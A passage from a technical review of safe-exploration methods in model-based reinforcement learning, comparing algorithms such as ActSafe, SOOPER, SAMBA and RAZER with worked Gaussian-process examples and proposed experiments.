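GPs do not scale well to camera images, so for those tasks As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions. The agent treats disagreement among the networks as epistemic uncertainty and adds a multiple of it to the predicted safety cost instead of searching for the worst plausible model. The right multiple is known in theory for a calibrated model, but here they had to choose it by hand.

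An untrained network cannot be used to identify safe policies, so the agents began with 200,000 warm-up steps during which safety violations did not count against them. The warm-up was less than 5% of the five million training steps, but a robot intended for a real building would have to collect these data under supervision or in a simulator. "Safe throughout learning" applies here only to the steps after the warm-up.

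With that qualification, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than three other algorithms on Safety Gym tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA.

In another experiment, the agents trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then moved to a similar one with different motors or floor friction. Versions of ActSafe without pessimism, or without its usual optimisation method, did not always transfer safely. In the original tasks, when the researchers replaced the optimiser with a standard method based on Lagrange multipliers, the agent broke its constraints during training even after the warm-up.

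ActSafe also did substantially better than a baseline called Greedy on three sparse-reward navigation tasks, and violated the constraint once on one of them. Greedy collects data by maximising task reward and places no value on information, so despite its name it does not maximise one-step information gain. Its poor results show that agents need a separate incentive to explore when rewards are sparse, but not how far ahead they should plan that exploration.

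### Learning without resets

ActSafe resets the system at the start of every episode. A drone in flight cannot be reset, and a policy that is safe from the usual starting point may be unsafe from the drone's current state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. Its constraint is also stricter, because the system must stay within its limits at every step, not just on average.

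They assume a safe set of states in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely, whatever the true dynamics turn out to be among the plausible models. For a drone, this might be slow flight in an open area. The agent can also move between any two states in this set. It then classifies policies of a fixed length H in two ways:

- A policy is in the pessimistic set if, under every plausible model and every possible disturbance, it respects all the limits and ends in the safe set of states.
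- A policy is in the optimistic set if it does so under at least one plausible model, with a small margin ε to spare.

If the model is calibrated and the margin is zero, the set of truly safe policies contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set. As the agent learns, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks. The agent runs only policies in the pessimistic set. It uses the optimistic set to judge which other policies might still be safe, and so whether further exploration could help.

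To explore, the agent looks for a pessimistic policy that would visit a highly uncertain input under at least one plausible model. The real system may not follow that model and may never reach the input. Prajapat and colleagues show that the agent learns something either way. If the system follows the plan, the agent reaches the uncertain input. If the system departs from the plan by more than small errors and noise can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the agent has just collected data there.

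The proof makes this precise. Let w be the width of the GP's confidence interval, 2βσ, and suppose that the plan reaches an input where w is at least ε_d. Assume for contradiction that w stays below a smaller threshold ε_c everywhere on the real path. The chosen model and the true dynamics then differ by less than ε_c at each step, so after h steps the real path is within

(ε_c + η)(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

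of the planned one. Here η is the largest possible disturbance, and L is the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference between two paths. The width w also cannot change faster than some rate L_w as the agent moves between neighbouring states. If the agent sets

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η)(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

then w must still be at least ε_c at the state that the agent actually reaches, which contradicts the assumption. Every such plan therefore yields at least one informative measurement. Because a GP can provide only a limited number of these, exploration ends after a finite number of plans.

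The formula also shows how model error restricts long plans. The table gives the multiplier 1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹ for a 20-step plan, and the smallest possible ε_d when the disturbance is at most 0.01 and L_w = 1.

| Growth of a difference per step (L) | Multiplier after 20 steps | Lowest possible ε_d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 187 | 1.87 |

In the last row, the agent cannot be sure of learning anything from a plan unless the target's confidence interval is at least 1.87 wide, so the guarantee allows it to stop exploring while the model is still very imprecise. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when L is greater than 1. A controller that actively corrects deviations can reduce L, and the problem largely disappears once L is below 1.

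### Exploring only where the task requires it

Learning the dynamics everywhere the agent can safely go may take a long time, and much of that knowledge may be useless for the task. Prajapat and colleagues therefore built SageDynX, an algorithm that compares estimates of the highest reward any optimistic policy could earn and a reward the best pessimistic policy is sure to earn. When the two are close, more exploration cannot help much, so the agent stops exploring. Until then, it looks for informative measurements that also serve the task, and replans as soon as it has collected one. Every plan includes a safe path back to the safe set of states, but the agent seldom has to use it.

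SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car that had to follow a track. It was compared with two alternatives. One used only prior data, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. Regret was the distance between each agent's position and that of a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the alternatives in both tasks. It took about 32 milliseconds to compute a sequence of controls for the car, which is fast enough for real-time use.

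The two-stage agent resembles ActSafe without resets, so the result suggests that exploring everything first is wasteful when mistakes in the task matter from the start. But regret counts every step spent away from the ideal path, so it inherently penalizes a separate exploration phase. Regret also does not measure which agent learned the better model of the dynamics, and an agent that will later face many tasks may still benefit from exploring more widely.

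The guarantee holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, but it requires a firm upper limit on the disturbances. If the limit is high enough to cover rare gusts, the agent has to plan for such a gust at every step. Prajapat and colleagues list this as a source of conservatism and suggest using a weaker, probabilistic constraint instead.

### Handing control to a cautious policy

SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a conservative policy obtained from a simulator or existing data. ActSafe uses such a policy to initialize a safe set, which it then expands. SOOPER instead keeps the policy available throughout every episode and gives it control whenever the learning policy is about to take too much risk.

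Before each action, the agent adds the safety cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy until the episode ends. If the sum is below the budget d, it takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

Suppose the agent has used 6 of its budget of 10. If the proposed action leads to familiar states, where the pessimistic estimate is 3, the agent goes ahead. If the action leads to unfamiliar states, where the estimate is 5, it hands over control. The unfamiliar states may be safe, but the agent cannot yet be sure of recovering from them within its budget. As the model improves, the estimate falls and the agent hands over control less often.

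The pessimistic estimate is the discounted sum of the predicted costs plus a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step. In the theory, this penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), so increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the penalty by 11. A longer effective horizon makes the safety check more cautious because model errors add up over more steps.

The agent trains its learning policy in simulation, where a trajectory ends at the point at which the conservative policy would take over. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the conservative policy would go on to earn. It therefore has a reason to avoid the handover whenever it can safely do better alone. In simulation, the policy maximises

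E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

where r is the task reward, including that final payment, and λ sets the weight on exploration. This is a discounted trajectory objective like SAMBA's, except that its exploration score is high where the model is uncertain.

Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe for including a phase in which the agent ignores the task. During this phase, the agent trains a policy that it later discards, and its task performance can be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER's single objective allows them to bound the total shortfall in reward over all N episodes. For suitable kernels, this total grows more slowly than N, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

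The guarantee requires the conservative policy to have, from every state, an expected future safety cost no higher than that of the best policy for the constrained task. This strict requirement includes states that the conservative policy would never enter by itself, where the simulator or existing data may provide little evidence about how it would behave.

SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, using a conservative policy from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. It stayed within its safety budget on all five tasks and, on each one, performed at least as well as any of the three comparison algorithms that also stayed within the budget. It remained safe when controlling a cart-pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when its conservative policy came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

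Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy and met the safety constraint throughout. As with ActSafe, the constraint limited only the average cost.

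### Reducing the conservatism

Vignola and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods tighten their constraints too much and depend on careful tuning of the exploration weight λ. Their algorithm, SBSRL, tries to reduce these problems while staying pessimistic. It samples dynamics models from the GP and requires a policy to be safe under all of them. It also lowers the cost limit slightly to allow for the gap between the true dynamics and the closest sample.

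This replaces a search for the worst plausible model, which is usually intractable, with a finite list of checks. The number of checks needed depends on the chance that a random model is close to the truth, which can be tiny. For a system with four state coordinates, moderately complex dynamics (a norm of 2 in the theory) and a sampling difficulty of 1 for the required precision, the paper's formula requires about 490,000 samples for 95% confidence. The experiments used 30, as did the ActSafe experiments. Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not extend to 30.

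SBSRL's exploration constraint sets a minimum for the uncertainty summed along the trajectory. If the best policy for the task is already informative enough, the agent does no extra exploring. When no safe policy reaches that minimum, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL approached the best policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before turning to the task. SBSRL remained safe on both the pendulum and the cart-pole, whereas a version that applied the constraint only to the GP's mean violated the constraint on both. On a real racing car, the version that relied on an average prediction also had higher collision costs than SBSRL. This agrees with the GP results for ActSafe.

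In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a budget for how much exploration can add to the mission cost. Their planner, Dual-gatekeeper, proposes several informative manoeuvres, each with a backup policy for continuing the mission. It discards any pair it cannot verify as safe, then any that would exceed the budget, and runs the most informative manoeuvre that remains. If none remains, the vehicle keeps to its previous safe plan. They apply this to a quadrotor with unknown aerodynamic drag and to a racing car with unknown tyre friction. They point out that a weighted exploration bonus may keep rewarding the agent for reducing uncertainty after this has stopped helping the mission, which a budget prevents.

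A simpler design lets the agent propose any informative action and adds a filter that corrects unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) does this for industrial process control, with an objective that rewards high variance and a safety layer that modifies the chosen actions. The filter is easy to add to an existing algorithm. However, As and colleagues warn that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. If the objective favors a dangerous region, the agent may spend its time at the border, where the filter repeatedly blocks it, instead of visiting informative places it could reach safely.

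### The computing cost

All of these planners have to evaluate a model many times, for many possible trajectories and several plausible versions of the dynamics. A GP soon becomes slow to use for this because of the cubic growth in computation mentioned earlier.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the GP with trigonometric functions and derives error bounds for the approximation, so that a planner can still certify its trajectories. The planner maximises the sum of the standard deviations along a planned path, subject to limits on the states, the actions and the final state. After each exploration step, it can reset the system or continue from the system's current state.

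*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) estimates the safety of each state as a weighted average of nearby measurements instead of using a GP. Its example is a rover with little computing power that has to find out which parts of a Martian landscape are safe. The method divides the map into a finite number of states and stores a running total for each, so a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states. The work per measurement stays constant however much data the rover has collected.

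On both simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, the rover certified nearly three times as many safe states as a GP-based method, in a fraction of the time and without a violation. The simpler estimator is less precise, however, because averaging over a neighbourhood of radius λ leaves an error of up to Lλ that more data cannot remove, where L now limits how fast safety can change with distance. If L is 0.5 per metre and λ is 2 metres, the error bound is 1 unit, so the rover may have to avoid states that are safe by less than that.

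The method also solves an easier problem than ActSafe does, because the rover knows exactly where each action will take it and has to learn only which places are safe and rewarding. It greedily picks the most uncertain certified state from which it might extend the safe set, then takes the shortest certified route there without considering what it could learn on the way.

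## Whether low confidence should attract or repel the agent

SAMBA and ActSafe both plan exploration over a whole trajectory, but SAMBA directs the agent toward existing data, where its leave-one-out score is high. ActSafe directs the agent to regions far from the data, where the standard deviations it adds up are high. An agent that looks only one step ahead also needs an exploration score, so the choice of direction is separate from the choice of horizon.

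Other reinforcement learning algorithms divide in the same way. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on planning with goals learned from people's preferences, contrasts three of them. MOPO subtracts a penalty for epistemic uncertainty to keep simulated trajectories close to its dataset. RUNE adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, and UNISafe builds a safety filter from uncertainty about the dynamics. *SOMBRL* (2025) adds epistemic uncertainty to the task reward, whereas *SHAPO* (2026) makes policy updates pessimistic about that uncertainty.

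Part of the disagreement comes from whether the agent can collect new data. MOPO learns from a fixed dataset, so it can never visit an unfamiliar region to correct its model. An agent that can visit one may learn something, provided the visit does no serious harm.

### One observation, two rankings

A small example shows how far apart the two kinds of score can be. Suppose a GP has a prior mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, with the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The noise variance is 0.1, and the agent has made one observation, y = 1 at x = 0. If κ = exp(−x²/2) is the kernel value between x and that observation, the mean and variance at x are

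μ = κ/1.1 and σ² = 1 − κ²/1.1

Removing the observation would return the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. The leave-one-out score ζ and the information gain g from a new observation are therefore

ζ = ½ [ μ²/σ² + 1/σ² − ln(1/σ²) − 1 ]

g = ½ ln(1 + σ²/0.1)

At x = 0, the variance is 0.091, so μ²/σ² is 9.09 and 1/σ² is 11. The score is ½ (9.09 + 11 − 2.40 − 1) = 8.35, and the information gain is ½ ln 1.909 = 0.32.

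| x | κ | μ | σ² | Leave-one-out score (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 8.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.983 | 0.008 | 1.19 |

The leave-one-out score and the information gain rank the points in opposite orders, as in the running example, and the leave-one-out score changes much more steeply. It falls by a factor of about 1,000 between x = 0 and x = 2, while the information gain rises less than fourfold. An agent using the leave-one-out score has almost no incentive to explore points two length-scales from its data.

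The leave-one-out score also depends on the reading, so it would be 44.7 at x = 0 if the agent had observed y = 3 instead of 1. A collision that changes a robot's speed far more than the model predicted could therefore raise the score at that location.

### Does the score measure what the agent can learn?

In an appendix, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues show that a training point contributes nothing to the score only if its output has no covariance with the output at the new input, given the other data. On this basis, they treat the score as a proxy for information about the training outputs and conclude that it indicates "how much we can learn about the current model".

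The example makes it possible to check both statements. The information that a new observation y′ provides about the whole function f has two parts:

I(y′; f) = I(y′; f(0)) + I(y′; f | f(0))

The first part is information about the function's value at the training input. The second is what y′ would reveal about the rest of the function if the agent already knew f(0). For this GP, the first part equals

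I(y′; f(0)) = ½ ln[ (σ² + 0.1) / (1 − κ² + 0.1) ]

| x | Information about f(0) | Information about the rest of f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The first statement is right about ranking in this example, since the leave-one-out score ranks the three inputs in the same order as the information about f(0). The conclusion about the model does not follow, because at x = 2 more than 99% of what the agent can learn is about parts of the function other than f(0).

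The score at x = 0 is also much larger than the information another observation there would provide, at 8.35 nats compared with 0.32. The leave-one-out score measures how much the agent's past observation changed its prediction, rather than how much it would learn from a future one. An agent that could measure anywhere and maximised only this score would keep returning to x = 0.

In SAMBA, the task cost prevents such extreme behaviour by giving the agent other reasons to move. The exploration term is better understood as a preference for predictions that existing data support, which may be useful for safety but does not measure information gain.

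### What SAMBA's maps show

The direct evidence for the leave-one-out score comes from the pendulum maps described earlier. The score favoured points away from the unsafe region, while entropy favoured points inside it, increasingly so as the training set grew from 20 to 40 to 100 points.

With 20 data points, most of the state space is unfamiliar, so entropy is high in many places. With 100, the places that random trajectories visit often have become familiar, so the rarely visited ones stand out by their higher entropy. A rarely visited safe region would also stand out.

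The maps also do not test the CVaR constraint, the part of SAMBA that is supposed to make the score safe. Both the training points and the mapped points came from random actions rather than from a policy trained under that constraint, so the maps cannot show whether it keeps most of the data safe in later rounds. They show that the two scores can point to different regions early in learning, but not how often an agent following either score would enter the unsafe region.

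### When the early data are unsafe

SAMBA assumes that safe observations outnumber unsafe ones and predicts that the leave-one-out score will be high near dense data. But observations made close together become redundant, so removing one changes little. If the agent in the example made a second observation of y = 1 at x = 0, the score there would fall from 8.35 to 0.15.

Having mostly safe data may therefore not be enough to keep the agent safe. Suppose the agent has ten readings of y = 1 at a safe input, x = 0, and one reading of y = 1 at an unsafe input, x = 5. The average leave-one-out score is about 0.003 at the safe input and 0.76 at the unsafe one.

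Ten readings at exactly the same input are an extreme case, but consecutive states on a smooth trajectory are often close together. The effect would be weaker if the safe data were more spread out.

Information gain also favours the unsafe input, x = 5, over the safe one, x = 0, with values of about 0.32 and 0.05 nats. It is higher still, at 1.20 nats, in the unvisited space between them. However, if most of the early data came from an unsafe region, information gain would tend to draw the agent out of that region, while the leave-one-out score could keep it there.

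Cowen-Rivers and colleagues can reply that they meant the score to work with the CVaR constraint, which penalises trajectories that the model predicts will enter the hazard. Even a single unsafe reading helps the model predict this. Their experiments support this combination but do not test the constraint with a different score.

### Seeking uncertainty inside a certified set

The case for seeking uncertainty is stronger when a separate constraint keeps the agent safe. Suppose y now measures safety, where negative values are unsafe, and the agent is allowed to visit only inputs where μ − 2σ is at least 0. After the one observation in the example, it can certify every input within 0.33 of x = 0 as safe. The inputs x = 1 and x = 2 have a higher information gain, but the agent is not yet allowed to visit them.

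Within this set, the information gain rises from 0.32 at the centre to 0.52 at the edge, while the leave-one-out score falls from 8.35 to 3.36. If the next reading is also 1, taking it at x = 0 moves the right-hand boundary of the certified set from 0.33 to 0.41, while taking it at the right-hand edge moves the boundary to 0.66.

Seeking uncertainty therefore enlarges the certified set faster, as long as the readings remain favourable. ActSafe (As et al.) relies on the same division of labour. Bottero and colleagues show that, even inside a certified set, the agent can sometimes do better than measuring the most uncertain input by choosing the measurement that would settle whether other inputs are safe.

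The drawback of this approach is that it requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues' theory requires at least one policy that satisfies the constraint, with some margin, under every model the agent initially considers possible. For their experiment with a real racing car, they obtained a starting model and policy from previously recorded trajectories.

SAMBA can begin with a random policy and no data. This is an advantage if nobody can supply a safe policy and a few violations are acceptable, as in a simulator or with a cheap robot surrounded by padding. The advantage disappears if the first violation could injure someone, because the leave-one-out score cannot make the initial random policy safe.

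### Safe regions beyond a gap

Another limitation of certified sets is that standard GP methods explore only locally. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agent is confident about safety near its observations but becomes less certain farther away. In the example, the lower bound μ − 2σ at x = 2 is −1.86, so the agent must treat that input as unsafe even if it is safe. If an unsafe gap separates two safe regions, an agent that starts in one may never certify the other.

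The theory of Vignola and colleagues has the same limit. It guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. A smaller safety margin can join otherwise separate regions, but not across a wide unsafe gap.

The leave-one-out score doesn't help, since it is close to zero on the far side of the gap. Information gain is high there, so without a constraint the agent might cross the gap to collect it. Neither score measures whether the far side is safe, so the agent needs that information from elsewhere.

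Li and colleagues obtain this from a related task, such as a simulation of the same machine. They model the old and new tasks together with one GP, so that plentiful old data can raise confidence about places where the agent has no new data. In their experiments, this reduced the data needed from the new task and allowed the agent to explore several separate safe regions. Their method saves time by doing the computation that depends only on the old data in advance.

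*GoSafe* (2021) instead tests controller settings outside the certified set while monitoring the system. If the trajectory reaches the boundary of the states from which a backup policy is known to work, the backup takes over and the algorithm records the test as a failure. The system must therefore approach danger slowly enough for the backup to prevent it.

Both methods choose inputs or controller settings directly, so they can try one on the far side of a gap without passing through those in between. A robot that must drive to reach the far side of an unsafe area has a harder problem because it needs a safe route, even if data from another robot show that the far side is safe.

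### Separating ignorance, noise and danger

Whether uncertainty should attract the agent also depends on what causes it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some exploration bonuses mix epistemic uncertainty with noise.

Suppose a windy place has an epistemic variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, while a calm place has 0.5 and 0.1. The total variance is 1.1 in the windy place and 0.6 in the calm one, so an agent that seeks the highest entropy of the next observation goes to the windy place. It gains only 0.05 nats of information there, compared with 0.90 in the calm place. Information gain already discounts noise, but maximizing it does not protect the agent from being blown off course.

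Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, give each concern its own term. Their planner, RAZER, uses an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and how noisy it will be. The average predicted variance estimates the noise, and disagreement among the networks estimates the epistemic uncertainty. For every sequence of actions, the planner minimises

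task cost + w₁ Σ(noise) − w₂ Σ(disagreement) + w₃ · (number of steps with P(unsafe) > δ)

Noise and disagreement enter as standard deviations, and the sums run over all steps of the plan. Noise raises the cost, while epistemic uncertainty lowers it. The last term adds a large penalty whenever the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state exceeds δ.

Low confidence can therefore attract and repel the agent at once, because the probability in the last term includes both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a robot expects to stop one metre from a drop. If the standard deviation of its position is 0.3 metres from noise and 0.4 metres from epistemic uncertainty, the total is 0.5 metres, and the chance of going over the edge is about 2.3%. With δ = 1%, the planner penalises this route despite its exploration bonus. If data from safer places reduce the epistemic part to 0.1 metres, the chance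 falls to about 0.08% and the penalty disappears.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested the terms in BridgeMaze, a simulated world where an agent must cross one of three bridges over lava. The upper bridge has walls but is the longest route, and the lower one has no walls. The middle bridge is short, but strong winds sometimes hit it. The agent collected five trajectories of 80 steps in each round and planned 30 steps ahead. PETS, a planner that minimises the average predicted cost without separate terms for uncertainty, found a route over the lower bridge and explored little else. With the exploration bonus, RAZER found that route and also explored much of the remaining space.

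They then gave both planners the same trained model and compared them over 50 runs. PETS reached the goal in only 58% of them because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER's success rate rose as the noise penalty increased, reaching as much as 96%. When the penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly.

Since the model was the same, the improvement from 58% to 96% came from avoiding noise, not from seeking epistemic uncertainty. Earlier, the bonus had led the agent to collect data from which the networks could learn where the wind was. The success rates describe planning after exploration, so they do not show how safe the exploration was.

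In other tests, RAZER did the following:

- It moved a box with a robot arm whose grip was unreliable in one area, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of 100 runs even with considerable noise. It did so by sliding the box along the table until it had left that area.
- It rarely exceeded a height limit with a running robot, in contrast to PETS, while learning the model from scratch.
- It kept a four-legged robot out of a forbidden area almost always, but with less accurate movements.

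The first and third of these tests used accurate noisy simulators in place of learned networks, so there was no epistemic uncertainty to explore. They support the treatment of noise and predicted danger but provide little evidence about the bonus. Vlastelica and colleagues also warn that an agent may enter an unsafe region if its model underestimates the uncertainty there. Unlike a certified safe set, their safety term does not guarantee against this.

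*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues for treating both kinds of uncertainty as risks. It applies CVaR to the agent's return, taken over both possible models of the environment and noise. This suits a navigation system that must avoid very long delays, whether they come from chance or from an inaccurate map. The planner accounts for how observations will change its beliefs, so it can still seek information that makes later decisions less risky. However, its objective gives no weight to information that won't affect the return, which makes it less suitable for an agent whose purpose is to learn the dynamics.

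### A test at a fixed horizon

A direct comparison would change only SAMBA's exploration score. One version would keep the leave-one-out score, another would use information gain, and a third would have no exploration term. All three would use the same GP, initial data, discount factor, CVaR limit and number of real steps.

The experimenters would also have to put the scores on a comparable scale. In the worked example, the leave-one-out score ranges from 0.008 to 8.35 and the information gain from 0.32 to 1.19. If both had the same weight, one could dominate the task cost while the other hardly affected it. It would be fairer to try several weights for each score and compare the versions with similar task returns.

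Each version should be run from three kinds of initial data: mostly safe, mostly unsafe, and safe but separated by a gap from another safe region. The main measurements would be the number of unsafe steps during learning and the model's error on a fixed set of safe states, including some far from the initial data. Model error matters because an agent could avoid every hazard by never learning anything new.

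The same comparison should then be repeated with a certified safe set in place of the CVaR constraint. If Cowen-Rivers and colleagues are right, and most of the initial data are safe, information gain should cause more unsafe steps than the leave-one-out score under the CVaR constraint. If the certified set keeps the agent safe, both scores should be equally safe inside it, and information gain should produce the more accurate model.

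## Whether a longer horizon keeps the agent out of traps

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' safety argument for planning ahead relied on the leave-one-out score. If the agent adds up information gain instead, a longer horizon keeps it out of some traps and only delays its entry into others. It can also draw the agent towards dangers that a one-step agent would never reach.

### Three traps

A rover explores a plain where every step yields 0.1 nats. It can also drive into a crater beside the plain, which yields 1 nat, but then it can never leave and learns nothing more. A one-step agent compares 1 with 0.1 and drives in. A planner compares 1 with the value of staying on the plain forever, 0.1/(1 − γ), so it stays out if γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.95, for example, staying is worth 2 nats. As in the earlier choice between actions L and R, the planner gives up a large gain now for smaller ones that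 add up to more.

But the plain cannot yield 0.1 nats forever, because the rover gradually learns what is there. Suppose the gain g halves with every 100 steps on the plain. Taking one more step there and then entering the crater is worth g + γ, while entering at once is worth 1. The planner therefore stays only while

g > 1 − γ

The rover drives into the crater after 100 steps at γ = 0.95, after about 330 at γ = 0.99, and after about 660 at γ = 0.999. Making the horizon ten times as long, from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999, therefore delays it by only about 330 steps. The rover makes the same decision with a frozen model, because it compares g/(1 − γ) with 1. With a fixed number of steps and no discount, it still enters the crater, but waits until its last step, when it can gain the extra nat without losing any later steps on the plain.

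Other dangers do not stop the agent from learning. On a steep slope, the rover might slide and damage its wheels but still learn 1 nat at every step. If the gains stay constant, the total discounted gain at γ = 0.95 is 20 nats on the slope and 2 on the plain. If the rover must first cross k steps of familiar ground that yield nothing, the gain from the slope falls to 20 × 0.95ᵏ, which is more than 2 for up to 44 steps. The planner will therefore cross up to 44 steps to reach the slope, compared with 21 at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. These limits stay the same if both places become less informative at the same rate as the rover explores them. A one-step agent never sets out, because the first step yields nothing and the plain yields 0.1.

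| Situation | One-step agent | Planner with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Crater gives 1 nat once, plain gives 0.1 forever | Enters | Stays out |
| Same crater, plain's gain halves every 100 steps | Enters at once | Enters after 100 steps |
| Slope gives 1 nat per step and is next to the plain | Enters | Enters |
| Same slope, 1 to 44 steps away without gain | Stays out | Enters |

A longer horizon protects the agent from losing future information. The planner avoids the crater because it would stop learning there, but only while it has enough left to learn elsewhere. Damage that leaves the agent able to learn does not reduce the summed information gain, and neither does harm to nearby people or property.

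Looking further ahead is most useful when a mistake can stop the agent permanently. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example with rewards instead of information. A robot averages about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one, but it can operate indefinitely only on the safe route, so that route earns more in the long run.

All these calculations assume the agent can predict what lies ahead. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent cannot tell which action is which, however far ahead it plans.

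### Curious agents in video games

Experiments with video games show both effects. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments where the only reward was the error in the agents' own predictions. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying only took an agent back to the start. In their words, death was "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death usually was boring, because the agents had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so they learned to stay alive. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores a familiar wall of bricks, while a long game produces patterns the agent has not seen.

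This protection can disappear once the safe parts of a game are familiar, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues found in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent received the game's rewards plus a bonus for unfamiliar observations. After it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The rover similarly turns to the crater once it has little left to learn from the plain.

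Neither bonus is information gain, and the skull-jumping is an informal observation without a count. Death in these games also only leads to a restart. How the designer treats death matters as much as the discount factor, because an agent loses much more by dying if its future bonuses stop at "game over". The authors warn that this could make the agent too cautious to attempt difficult manoeuvres.

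### Requiring a way back

The guarantees of many exploration algorithms assume an ergodic environment, where some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot return to the air by itself. They therefore let the agent plan for exploration bonuses over a long horizon, but only using policies that will probably leave it able to get back.

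Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T, with probability 1 − γ at each step. This matches Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the discount as a chance of having to leave. An outward policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home after the recall with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Here δ is the chance of success, whereas in earlier sections it was the chance of failure.

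The same return policy has to work across the possible environments. An agent that knows the way home is either north or west, but not which, is not safe just because one of them must be open. Labelling individual states as safe or unsafe is also not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

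Planning with the average of the possible environments can also be badly misleading. For example, a valley's only exit might be equally likely to be open or permanently blocked. In the average model, each attempt to leave succeeds independently with probability 50%, so the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so the chance of getting out is 50%.

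Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the constraint with a stricter one that takes much less work to check. It uses the average model with a penalty for uncertainty,

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)) ]

where P is the unknown transition probability, p is its average and the sum runs over all next states s′. The agent then plans in two steps:

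1. For every state s, find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home. Call this chance v(s). It is a lower bound on the true chance.
2. Find the outward policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards and exploration bonuses, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ.

The first step is an ordinary planning problem, and linear programming can solve the second. In the valley example, the penalty is −0.5 for each attempt to leave, so the lower bound on the chance of return is zero. With half that penalty, the bound would equal the true chance of 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel also found the penalty about twice as large as necessary in their grid experiments.

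In those grids, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one grid, moving east would bring large exploration bonuses, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back, so the true chance of return is 80%. The agent stays put if δ = 1 and moves east if δ is low enough. Because the method doubles the estimated chance of failure, it puts the chance of return at only 60%.

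Adding the safety constraint increased the share of squares the agent explored in randomly generated grids. Without the constraint, the agent often dropped into a place it could not leave and explored no further.

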